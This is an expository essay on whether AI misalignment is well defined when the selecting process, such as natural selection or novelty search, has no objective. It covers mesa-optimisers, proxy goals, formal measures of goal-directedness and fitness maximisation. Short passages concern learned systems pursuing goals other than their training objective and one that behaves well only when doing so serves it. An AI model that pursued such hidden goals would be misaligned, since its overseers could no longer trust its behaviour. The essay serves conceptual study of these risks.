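# Whether misalignment is well defined for natural selection and other searches without an objective

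## The misalignment claim and the argument that it is ill defined

Researchers who work on the safety of artificial intelligence call a system misaligned when its goals differ from the goals its makers had for it. This comparison is fairly easy to make for a chatbot or a robot, since somebody wanted the machine to do one thing and it does another. The most quoted example, however, is the human species. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and many of those descendants now use contraception. Critics answer that natural selection is not the kind of thing that has goals, so humans cannot have strayed from them. People who deliberately build search algorithms without an objective can make the same argument about what their algorithms produce. If the argument is right, the claim that such products are misaligned with the process that made them is ill defined, because that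 process had no goals to compare with theirs.

### The argument from evolution

Natural selection changes a population over generations because some heritable types survive and reproduce better than others. Fitness measures how many descendants or gene copies a type can expect to leave, and biologists use different versions of it in different models. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, gives an example in which light-coloured peppered moths have 300 offspring each and 1% of the offspring survive to breed, so the light type has a fitness of 3. In a sooty city, a gene variant for dark colour raises survival to 1.33% and fitness to 4. Over seven generations, the ratio of dark to light moths grows by a factor of (4/3)⁷, or about 7.5, so a dark type that began as half the population ends up as almost 90% of it.

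Inclusive fitness is an individual's effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so helping a sister raise two extra young counts as much as raising one extra of one's own. Writers on AI usually use the term "inclusive genetic fitness" for roughly this quantity.

Sotala, who thinks the argument from evolution fails, sets it out in three steps:

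1. Evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness.
2. Humans did not end up pursuing inclusive fitness. They use contraception to avoid having children, for example.
3. So if people train an AI system for some X, they should not expect it to pursue X.

On this account, humans instead pursue proxies. A proxy is something that a product of a search or selection process (an organism, program or agent) pursues because it correlated with success under the conditions in which selection acted. Hunger is the usual example. It kept people fed when food was scarce, but Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman point out in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) that obesity and drug addiction now kill more people in rich countries than starvation does.

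Nate Soares gave the argument its most influential form in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He argues that apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, and that they cannot reason about their genes. Humans can, but they did not start eating and mating for the sake of their genes once they understood the connection, and they invented condoms. *A lot of people want kids*, on the website of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that many people want children but points out that sperm banks have to pay their donors. It also imagines a treatment that makes a child immune to every illness by replacing all the DNA in the child's cells with other molecular machinery. Soares and Yudkowsky expect that parents would come to accept it gladly, which suggests to them that people care about children and hardly at all about genes.

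In an earlier essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky described what a match would have looked like. He wrote that agents who cared only about inclusive fitness would never have sex with birth control, would give up sweets as soon as sweets harmed their reproduction, and would look after their grandchildren only until they themselves became a net drain on the family, when they would kill themselves. Nobody thinks humans are like that, but people disagree about what follows from this.

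The conclusions people draw vary in strength. Soares holds that a system's alignment will predictably fail to carry over once its abilities reach far beyond its training. A commenter on tailcalled's 2024 post *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* defends the weaker claim that a system trained for X may fail to want X even when it fully understands X and knows that training for X produced it, with humans as the only example so far. The critical essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts only that selecting things by a criterion can produce something with other goals. How heavily the argument relies on premise 1 depends on which of these conclusions it is meant to support.

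### Base objectives and inner alignment

The comparison between humans and trained systems is older than its present vocabulary. Most of that vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Earlier discussions of human nature and evolution had produced the term "optimization daemon", which Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace, partly because it made what it described sound like a person.

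Hubinger and colleagues start with the example of a bottle cap, which a designer optimised to keep water in but which optimises nothing itself. A trained neural network may be like the cap, or it may run a search of its own, weighing possible plans against some standard. In the second case there are two optimisers. The outer one is the learning algorithm, which chooses among candidate networks according to its base objective. The inner one is the network, which they call a mesa-optimiser (from the Greek for "below"), and the standard it uses to weigh plans is its mesa-objective. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between these two objectives, and outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended.

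Their toy case is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will score equally well in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, only the agent that seeks doors still does what the reward function rewards.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an illustration. They write that, to a first approximation, evolution selects organisms by their inclusive fitness. Plants only carry out heuristics that selection has fixed in them, but human brains also plan. When a person decides not to have children, the brain's objective may be departing from evolution's. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that the real situation is more complicated and that the analogy would not survive close scrutiny. They offer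 it as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as an existence proof.

An analogy can work with a loose sense of "objective", but an existence proof requires natural selection to have a base objective. If it has none, then humans are not an instance of a gap between a base objective and a mesa-objective, and their history cannot show that such gaps occur.

### What a misalignment claim contains

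A complete misalignment claim has four parts. In the maze example, they are a process (training), a target (the reward for reaching doors), the product's own goals (reaching red things) and a mismatch between the target and those goals, which becomes visible when the doors are blue. In this report, "target" means whatever a product's goals are compared with in such a claim. Anyone can find the maze agent's target by reading the code.

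*Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a 2023 dialogue between TekhneMakre and Jacob Cannell, shows that every part of the misalignment claim is open to argument in the case of humans. TekhneMakre thinks the relevant process is the particular lineage of selection that led to humans, rather than the general tendency of self-copying patterns to become common, because that lineage did nearly all the shaping of human beings. For the product, Cannell chooses humanity as a whole, whose numbers exceed those of a typical great ape species by more than four orders of magnitude, while TekhneMakre looks at individuals, few of whom have any interest in donating sperm.

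Cannell and TekhneMakre also measure the mismatch differently. Cannell suggests that in principle one could multiply the two utility functions together across the possible states of the world to see how far they agree. In practice nobody can write down the function that a human brain pursues, so Cannell judges by results. Human fitness has soared over the some ten thousand years that brains have been steering the world towards their own ends, and Cannell concludes that any mismatch must have been small. TekhneMakre thinks intentions are evidence as well, and that people's stated and felt intentions have little to do with spreading their genes. The two reach opposite answers because they interpret the unspecified parts of the claim differently, and little of their disagreement is about birth rates.

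### The objection

Both of them began by granting that there was a target. The objection denies it:

1. Misalignment is a relation to a target. A product is misaligned with something or it is not misaligned at all.
2. A search without an objective has no target.
3. So the relation is undefined for the products of such a search.

To apply the argument to humans, the objector adds that natural selection is a search without an objective. People who build search algorithms have said the same for their own reasons. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), describe natural evolution as an open-ended process that "lacks a final objective". Woolley and Stanley (2011) observe that nobody set flight or human-level intelligence as a goal in advance. Lehman and Stanley used this idea to build novelty search, an algorithm that selects candidates for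 behaving differently from those already found. Their paper *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) argues that an objective can steer a search away from the outcome that the objective describes.

Novelty search is a kind of open-ended search, which is any process meant to keep producing new kinds of products with no final goal state. Ecoffet and colleagues cite Tierra as an early example. Tierra is a digital world in which self-copying programs share one memory. Its designer wrote the first such program by hand, and evolution then produced parasites, followed by parasites of those parasites.

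Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, apply something close to the objection to AI. They argue that open-ended systems do not optimise a fixed, explicit objective, so alignment in such systems cannot mean matching a reward set in advance. Yet in the same passage they offer biological evolution as the standard analogy for how such systems go wrong, and say that evolution optimises inclusive fitness. These claims are hard to reconcile without a clearer account of what "objective" means.

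Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three things: the ideal objective of a search, which is what its designer hopes to get from it; its explicit incentives, which are the selection pressure it actually applies; and agent incentives, which are what a product of the search in effect pursues. They say that evolution's explicit incentives are survival and reproduction, and that human desires diverge from them. Lehman is a co-author of this paper too, but the two views need not conflict, since a search might have no end goal and still have a rule for what it keeps. In that case, premise 2 is a substantive claim about particular searches and does not follow from the words "without an objective". Premise 1 leaves open whether the target has to belong to the process, and a product can also fail to match its designer's hopes.

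Critics of the evolution argument differ in how hard they press the objection. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* says the obvious problem is that evolution is not a person and has no goals, but allows that the argument can at least get started if evolution is treated as analogous to a loss function, the quantity that training drives down. TekhneMakre came to accept the objection by the end of the dialogue with Cannell, concluding that evolution has no utility function, because it does not plan ahead, and that "misaligned" was the wrong word for humans. TekhneMakre kept the substance of the claim under a new term, "selection-misaligned", for an agent that came out of strong selection for X and pursues something else.

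### Ill defined, false and unknown

A train is late if it arrives after the time in the timetable. The claim that a train is late is false if it came on time, and we may not know whether the claim is true if the station clock has stopped. The claim is ill defined if the line has no timetable, and no further facts about the train would settle it.

Arguments about evolution often shift between calling the misalignment claim false, unknown and undefined. Cannell holds that it is false, or nearly so, because humans score enormously well by the measure that counts. The maze agent is an example of the unknown case as long as every door it meets is red. There is a target, and the agent may well have a goal, but its behavior can't show an observer whether the two agree. The objection from missing objectives is that the claim is undefined, which means that "aligned with natural selection" is undefined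 too, a consequence its supporters sometimes overlook. A critic who argues that evolution has no goals can therefore count the eight billion people alive as a success by evolution's standards only as a fallback argument. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes both points, which are consistent only if the second assumes, for the sake of argument, that evolution has goals.

### Four ways a target can fail

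Misalignment is most clearly ill defined when there is no target to be misaligned with. Premise 2 is that there is no target, and TekhneMakre came to accept this for evolution, at least if a target has to be an agent's goal.

There could instead be several targets, with no reason to prefer one. tailcalled asks which organisms selection has favoured most and finds that the answer depends on the measure. By number of individuals, it is supposedly *Pelagibacter communis*, a bacterium with some 10²⁸ members. By mass it is plants, probably trees, and by energy flow it is algae and grasses. Humans come first on none of these measures, though one commenter proposed "energy controlled", on which they would. Another objected that scoring whole species is a category error, because selection works locally and on individuals. That would shorten the list of candidates, but not obviously to one, because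 biologists' measures of individual fitness also differ.

A target might also change while the process is running. In Sotala's example, most moths were light until factories blackened the cities and dark colouring became better camouflage. When the air cleared, light moths became common again. Anyone who takes colour as the target therefore has to specify the period. One could reply that the target was fitness, which stayed the same throughout, so Sotala also argues that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait.

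Finally, a target might exist only relative to an observer. Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer outside the system. The system's output must keep surprising an observer who has stopped learning, and an observer who keeps watching must get better at predicting it. With a different observer, the same system may no longer qualify. No definition of open-endedness is universally accepted. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language models, attributes the disagreement to the fact that most definitions require researchers to choose in advance what they will look at, while open-ended systems produce novelty in directions that nobody can fully foresee. A target derived from such a definition would depend partly on the researcher's choices. One of tailcalled's commenters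 suspects the same of natural selection, and compares picking its winner to declaring one stream in a river delta the most successful at reaching the sea.

These failures would make "misalignment" ill defined in different ways. If a train has two rival timetables, "late" is ambiguous. If the railway revises the timetable during the journey, whether the train is late depends on the hour, and if the timetable exists only in a passenger's head, it depends on the passenger. In these three cases "late" can still be used once somebody specifies the timetable, the hour or the passenger, but if there is no timetable, there is nothing to specify. Evidence for one failure is therefore not evidence for another, and each must be tested separately on natural selection, novelty search and newer systems whose criteria change as they run. Whether a target is missing altogether depends on what it takes for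 a process to have a goal.

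## Tests for saying that a process has a goal

To check whether a search without an objective lacks a target, we first need to define what having a goal requires. If it requires conscious intention, natural selection has no goal, but neither do bacteria or thermostats, which biologists and engineers often describe as having goals. Philosophers and computer scientists have therefore proposed tests that don't require a mind. A thermostat set to keep a room at 20°C and a ball released on the inside wall of a bowl show how these tests differ. Most people would say that the thermostat has a goal in some minimal sense and that the ball doesn't.

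### Persistence and plasticity

The oldest of these tests is based only on behaviour. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, traces it to a mid-twentieth-century debate in which the philosopher Ernest Nagel identified plasticity and persistence as two marks of a goal-directed system. Plasticity is the ability to reach the same end from many starting points and by different routes, and persistence is the ability to compensate for disturbances and stay on course. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%.

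Writers on AI alignment have used much the same idea to define an optimising system. Such a system tends to move from anywhere in a large set of states, its basin of attraction, into a smaller set of target states, and it still gets there after a disturbance that leaves it inside the basin. A program that finds the square root of two by repeated correction qualifies, because it still reaches the right answer if someone overwrites its estimate halfway through. Colliding billiard balls do not qualify, since moving one changes where they all come to rest. Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap does not qualify either, because it does not bring back a drop that has escaped, so its set of target states is no smaller than its basin.

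The thermostat passes this test. It brings the room to 20°C from 12°C or 17°C, and if someone opens a window, it runs the heating for longer. Unfortunately, the ball passes too. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the wall and returns there after a nudge.

Nagel did not want to count the ball as having a goal. He took a further requirement, "orthogonality", from the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff to exclude anything that follows from simple physical law. Okasha finds the requirement somewhat obscure, but roughly, the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently. An electrician can disconnect the boiler so that the room goes cold without being reheated, but the ball's return can't be separated from the slope it stands on. However, thermostats also obey physical law, and it is hard to say how simple a law has to be before it rules out a goal.

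*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of lifelike patterns in a computer simulation called Lenia, reports another restriction, from the systems theorist Francis Heylighen. He defines goal-directedness as convergence to an attractor, but only in systems that a flow of energy keeps far from equilibrium. This excludes the ball and also Lenia, which meets many of the classic criteria but has no obvious energy variable. The paper leaves open whether the shape of the basin of attraction alone could provide a measure of goal-directedness. One can also accept that the ball has a goal, but only to a very slight degree, because a ridge across the bowl would stop it. A robot assigned to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over the ridge.

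*A Matter of Time* (2026) sets a much stricter standard, under which a system is goal-directed when it tends to maintain or recover the conditions of its own continued existence. A bacterium meets this standard. The ball does not, and neither does the thermostat, because the thermostat's set point comes from a designer and a cold room does not threaten its survival. This may be a good account of what is special about organisms, but under it the maze agent that seeks red things would have no goal, so it is a poor general test for misalignment.

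Okasha thinks that purely behavioural definitions have failed. They count the ball as goal-directed, do not single out one goal, and are hard to apply to goals that a system never reaches, as when a salmon swims towards the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up. He thinks the better candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. A thermostat has something like this, since it compares its dial setting with its thermometer reading, but the ball does not. However, to cover the growth of a tadpole into a frog, genes would have to represent the adult form, which is controversial. If no shared mechanism is found, Okasha suggests, the things that people call goal-directed may have in common only that they remind us of somebody trying to do something.

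The choice between these tests matters for the objection. A lineage that repeatedly evolved the same trait from different starting points might pass the behavioural test, but it is hard to see where an internal representation of natural selection's goal would be.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett held that we are entitled to ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. To predict this way is to take what he called the intentional stance, in which we treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and work out what such an agent would do. In the physical stance, by contrast, we predict a system's behaviour from its make-up and the laws of physics.

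*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) goes through some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict that a thrown stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola to be explained. The ball in the bowl is similar. It overshoots the bottom and rocks back and forth before it settles, which mechanics predicts and a desire to be at the bottom does not. So the intentional stance, unlike the test of persistence and plasticity, separates the ball from the thermostat, though not by much. The thermostat is borderline because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near 20°C" are about equally simple and predict the same things.

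Their other example is the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "It wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal of what it does. A system can therefore merit the intentional stance without the inner search that Hubinger and colleagues require of a mesa-optimiser, so the two tests for goals can give different results for the same network.

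Attributing a goal to a process may predict its behavior well in ordinary conditions but fail outside them. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which take long detours to reach their prey and seem to plan the route in advance. Experiments showed that they follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view. Someone who assumed the spiders were planning would have predicted the usual detours correctly but been wrong about how the spiders choose them.

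Dennett accepted that his test makes goals depend partly on the observer. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises his position as the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether something is a goal-directed agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent, and questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents in principle. If natural selection had a target only in this sense, that target would depend partly on the observer.

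### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a goal that it pursues with some rate of error. Let D be the average probability that all the device descriptions give to the observed behaviour, with each description weighted by its prior plausibility, and let G be the same average for the agent descriptions. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

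P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

One experiment compared device and agent descriptions of a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device description, the triangle's next move depended on its last move and whatever was in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. Under the agent description, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent description by about 940 to one. They rose to almost 100,000 to one when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon only 36 steps away, because that balloon was so hard to reach by accident.

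The test's result depends on which goals the observer allows. It classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device. The triangle could also be described as having the goal of avoiding walls, but the experimenters had allowed only the four balloons as goals, so the test could not have chosen that description.

Whether a process counts as having a goal also depends on how the observer weighs simplicity. Suppose each description gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and the rule and the goal fit the thermostat's behaviour equally well. If they are equally long, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is one half. If the goal is three bits shorter, the probability rises to 8/9. Using a different description language could easily add or remove a difference that small.

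### Better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with chance instead of with a mechanical rule. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, starts from a utility function U, which scores outcomes. For each level of competence they construct the most random behaviour that still achieves that level. With a single decision, this behaviour chooses option d in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(β·U(d, s)), where U(d, s) is the expected utility. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches the best option. MEG is the predictive advantage over random guessing at whichever β fits best:

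MEG = max over β of the average of [log q(d | s) − log(1/n)].

Here q is the model's probability for the option taken, and n is the number of options. For a series of decisions, the terms are added up.

In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best-fitting model also gives that move a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The same arithmetic applies to a thermostat that finds the room too cold or too warm equally often and turns the heating on or off. If its switch sticks and it makes the right choice 80% of the time, it scores 0.19. If it never fails, it scores the maximum of 0.69 per decision, even though a thermostat is a borderline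 case for the intentional stance.

The ball's score depends on when it is measured. If its direction of movement is the "decision" and nearness to the bottom is the utility, the score is 0.69 at the moment of release, because the ball always moves towards the bottom. While it rocks back and forth, it moves away from the bottom about as often as towards it, and the score falls to nearly zero. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. In the extreme case, any deterministic system gets the maximum score if the observer allows utility functions over the system's own actions. They conclude that the score measures how much evidence of a goal a set of variables provides, and that a low score doesn't show the absence of a goal. Measuring MEG also requires the ability to run different policies in the environment, which nobody can do with the history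 of life on Earth.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) points out that MEG models one decision-maker in an otherwise passive environment. When two mice race for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes MEG hard to apply to evolution, because organisms are a large part of one another's environment. The paper concludes that a measure of this kind captures how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. In September 2026, *Math for AI safety*, an invitation to mathematicians, still called for precise definitions of "goal" and "belief".

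### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Even if a system passes any of these tests, it may still be unclear which goal it has. The thermostat's goal might be to keep the room at 20°C or to keep its own sensor at 20°C. Rajcic and Søgaard raise the same question about the mouse, which might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

MacDermott and colleagues tested a measure of goal-directedness on an agent in a grid of 4 by 10 squares. They enlarged the agent's goal region from one square to four and calculated the best behaviour for each version. The larger the region, the less goal-directed the agent appeared with respect to its actual reward. But the agent went to the nearest squares of the region. A goal covering only those squares still predicted its behaviour very well, so an observer who did not know the reward would have preferred this narrower, wrong goal.

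The ambiguity remains even if the agent is perfectly rational. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. An optimal agent's behaviour in a given environment determines the reward only up to a "potential". For any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward at every step, where γ is the discount on future rewards, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. This is because the additions cancel out along any endless path, except for a term for the starting state, which no choice can affect.

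Once the agent may also be irrational, the choice of goals becomes unlimited. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour. A pair fits the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π. They prove that for every behaviour and every reward function there is a planner that makes them fit. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. In the case of the thermostat, all of these pairs fit:

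- It aims at 20°C and is good at achieving it.
- It aims to stay away from 20°C and always picks the worst option.
- It has no goal and is simply wired to switch as it does.
- Its goal is to switch exactly as it does, and it always succeeds.
- It is averse to switching exactly as it does, and always does what it is most averse to.

### Whether simplicity or more experiments can help

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair, meaning the one produced by the shortest computer program, does not help enough. A few more instructions turn a program for the behaviour into a program for any of the last three descriptions, so these absurd descriptions are close to the shortest possible. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length, so a sensible goal and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

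Both results assume a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. It is only a conjecture that a sensible account of human goals is much longer than the absurd accounts. The evidence offered for it is that human bias is messy and that people disagree about what is rational. The conjecture is weaker for a thermostat, because its sensible description is short anyway, but descriptions of the thermostat's goal and of the opposite goal are still about the same length.

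Counterfactual tests seem more promising, but they still leave the goal ambiguous. If someone holds a match under a thermostat's sensor, the heating goes off while the room gets colder, which suggests that the goal concerned the sensor. But one could also say that the goal was a warm room and that the match gave the thermostat a false belief. The ambiguity remains even in Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, where the observer knows from the start what the agent would do in every possible state and so has nothing to learn from another experiment.

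Experiments do help once the observer assumes something about the agent's competence. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that what an observer learns about an agent's reward will carry over to a new environment if the agent is observed in environments that differ enough in how actions lead to new states. This holds even though the reward is not fully identified. Similarly, in the maze with blue doors, an agent that goes to a red object reveals a preference for red only if we assume that it can recognize a door.

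Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, and argue that people must share some of them because they often agree about one another's aims and mistakes. The formal measures also contain them. Orseau and colleagues assume an agent that usually takes the best action. MacDermott and colleagues allow β to be negative, so a thermostat with its wires crossed, which heats a warm room but not a cold one, scores the same 0.69 as a working one. They suggest adding a minus sign to the score of anything that does worse than chance. It is much less clear what to assume for natural selection. If selection sometimes lowers fitness, one person can conclude that fitness was never its goal, and another that it pursues fitness badly.

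### The same difficulty for products

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about humans, who are the product of evolution in the argument from evolution. A critic who says that evolution has no target because many goals would fit its behaviour must therefore explain why human goals are any more definite. One reply is to assume that human decisions were nearly optimal in our ancestors' environments, and to infer human goals from that. Armstrong and Mindermann reject this because it assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case". Whether or not they are right, the assumption would settle the question of misalignment before anyone had looked at the evidence.

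The problem of identifying goals is more acute for trained systems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that we can infer what a dog believes from what it does because we know roughly what dogs want. With a language model, we are unsure of both its beliefs and its drives, and there may be no fact about which of several equally good interpretations is true. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines an agent's internal representations as well as its behaviour, because a system with the wrong goals may behave well when good behaviour is useful to it.

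Examining a system's internal machinery is the best available solution, and it fits Okasha's preference for inner representations. It could also justify treating the products of a search differently from the search itself, if people or networks turn out to represent their goals and natural selection does not. But it requires a way to recognise a goal in the machinery. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* describes classifiers trained on the internals of networks, with networks that received sparse rewards as the examples of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this approach does not solve the problem of grain, because one must still distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it.

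### What a goal ascription must specify

Anyone who ascribes a goal to a process or a product should therefore state:

1. What the system is, and which of its changes count as its choices. For the thermostat, these are the times when it turns the heating on or off.
2. What the goal is, in how much detail and over what period. "Warmth" is too vague to test, and "this room at 20°C all winter" is not.
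3. From which starting points, and after which disturbances, the system should still reach it.
4. Which rival explanation the goal has to beat, whether chance or a mechanical rule, and how much weight simplicity gets.
5. How competently the system is supposed to pursue the goal, and what reason there is to think so apart from the behaviour that the goal is meant to explain.

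## Whether natural selection maximises fitness

The usual candidate for natural selection's goal is fitness. Ecology textbooks state that selection maximises fitness, and the argument from evolution seems to rely on the same idea in its first premise, that evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness. But most population geneticists, who use mathematics to study how gene frequencies change, doubt that this idea can be justified. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, describes a rift between the two fields, with ecologists routinely assuming what population geneticists think is false or unproved. Much of the disagreement is about which quantity selection is supposed to increase, and an equation that both sides accept helps to distinguish the possibilities.

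### The Price equation

In 1972 George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next, two years after he had published a version for gene frequencies. In the simplest case, each parent reproduces alone. Parent i has a trait value zᵢ, such as its height, and leaves wᵢ offspring, whose average trait value is zᵢ + Δzᵢ. A parent with more offspring contributes more to the new average, which is therefore

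z̄′ = [sum of wᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ)] / [sum of wᵢ].

Dividing the top and bottom by the number of parents turns the sums into averages over parents, written E:

z̄′ = [E(wz) + E(wΔz)] / w̄.

The last step is to subtract the old average, z̄. The covariance of w and z, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is E(wz) − w̄z̄, so

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

The part with the covariance is the selection term, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other part is the transmission term, which is zero if offspring have the same trait value as their parents. Suppose half the parents are 1 metre tall and have one offspring each, while the other half are 2 metres tall and have three each. The covariance is 0.5 and mean fitness is 2, so the selection term is 0.25. If the offspring are as tall as their parents, average height rises from 1.5 to 1.75 metres.

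The equation is bookkeeping and holds whatever happens to the population, so it can't by itself show that selection raises anything. But the trait can be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which gives

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + E(wΔw)/w̄.

A variance is never negative, so the selection term never lowers mean fitness. Whether mean fitness rises also depends on whether offspring are as fit as their parents, and in some ordinary situations they are not.

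### Trees and bushes

Imagine a plant that comes in two inherited forms, bushes and trees. Trees make up a fraction p of the population, and the more of them there are, the more shade falls on everyone. A bush leaves 4 − 3p offspring and a tree leaves 4.5 − 3p. At every value of p, a tree leaves half an offspring more than a bush, so trees always spread. Mean fitness is

(1 − p)(4 − 3p) + p(4.5 − 3p) = 4 − 2.5p,

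which falls from 4 when there are only bushes to 1.5 when there are only trees. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because the fitness of each type depends on how common the types are.

One generation, starting from equal numbers, looks like this:

| | Now | Next generation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trees | 0.5 | 0.545 |
| Fitness of a bush | 2.5 | 2.364 |
| Fitness of a tree | 3 | 2.864 |
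| Mean fitness | 2.75 | 2.636 |

The variance in fitness is 0.0625, so the selection term is 0.0625/2.75, or +0.023. This is how much mean fitness would have risen if trees had become more common without casting any more shade. The extra shade reduces every plant's offspring by 0.136, so the transmission term is −0.136, and the total change is −0.114. By the time trees have completely replaced bushes, selection has added 0.5 to mean fitness and the worsened environment has subtracted 3.

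The numbers are invented, but the biology is realistic. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Competitive games among plants*, extra height benefits a plant among shorter neighbours, but fitness declines as tall plants take over, because they capture no more light than short plants did and use more resources to grow tall. *Latitudinal effects on crown shape evolution* simulated the evolution of tree crowns and found that the evolved shape was always far from the most productive one, because competition for light forces trees to invest in large trunks.

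The test of persistence and plasticity gives an awkward result here for the view that selection aims at high mean fitness. Any mixture of trees and bushes moves towards all trees. If a storm kills many of the trees but spares the bushes, mean fitness jumps, and selection then brings it back down. Judged by its behaviour alone, the process seems to aim at trees, or even at low mean fitness.

### Two readings of Fisher's theorem

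R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", from 1930, is the best-known mathematical support for the idea that selection maximises fitness. It equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. On the older reading, this implies that a population's mean fitness can't fall under natural selection. Sewall Wright took the theorem to support his picture of an "adaptive landscape", in which height represents mean fitness and selection drives a population up the nearest hill. The trees are a counterexample to the older reading, and Birch notes that Fisher opposed it too and constructed his own example of falling mean fitness.

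Price proposed a different reading in 1972, and Warren Ewens brought it to the attention of population geneticists in 1989. They took the theorem to be about only part of the change in mean fitness. For organisms with two copies of each gene, Fisher gave every gene variant an "average effect" β, which is roughly how much an individual's fitness changes, on average, with one more copy of that variant. An individual's fitness is the sum of the average effects of its two variants plus a remainder, which averages out to zero over the population. If selection changes the frequency of variant i from Pᵢ to Pᵢ′ while the average effects keep their old values, mean fitness changes by

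2 × [sum of (Pᵢ′ − Pᵢ)βᵢ] = (additive genetic variance in fitness) / (mean fitness).

The additive genetic variance is the part of the variance in fitness that the average effects account for. It can't be negative, so on this reading the theorem is always true. We assumed that the trees reproduce asexually, so all their variance in fitness counts, and the theorem gives the +0.023.

The remaining dispute is whether this partial change is the change due to natural selection. *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Grafen 2018) gives the best defence of the view that it is. In one example, three genotypes have fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 and make up 20%, 40% and 40% of a population. Mean fitness rises by 0.007 in one generation if the organisms mate at random and by 0.022 if they fertilise themselves. But selection acts through the number of offspring each genotype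 leaves, which is the same in both cases. The partial change is also the same, at 0.011. The difference between the total and partial changes comes from how mating combines the variants into new pairs. This can change the average of a trait even when all the genotypes are equally fit, so it would be odd to count it as selection.

Grafen also leaves out effects like the extra shade, on the grounds that selection acts only on the fitness differences that exist now, and the shade comes later. Birch replies that selection causes the extra shade by making trees more common, so the partial change omits one of selection's effects. Birch thinks that restricting the claim to selection in a constant environment would make it empty in the cases at issue, because selection there can't act without changing the environment. In the plant example, every tree that replaces a bush adds shade.

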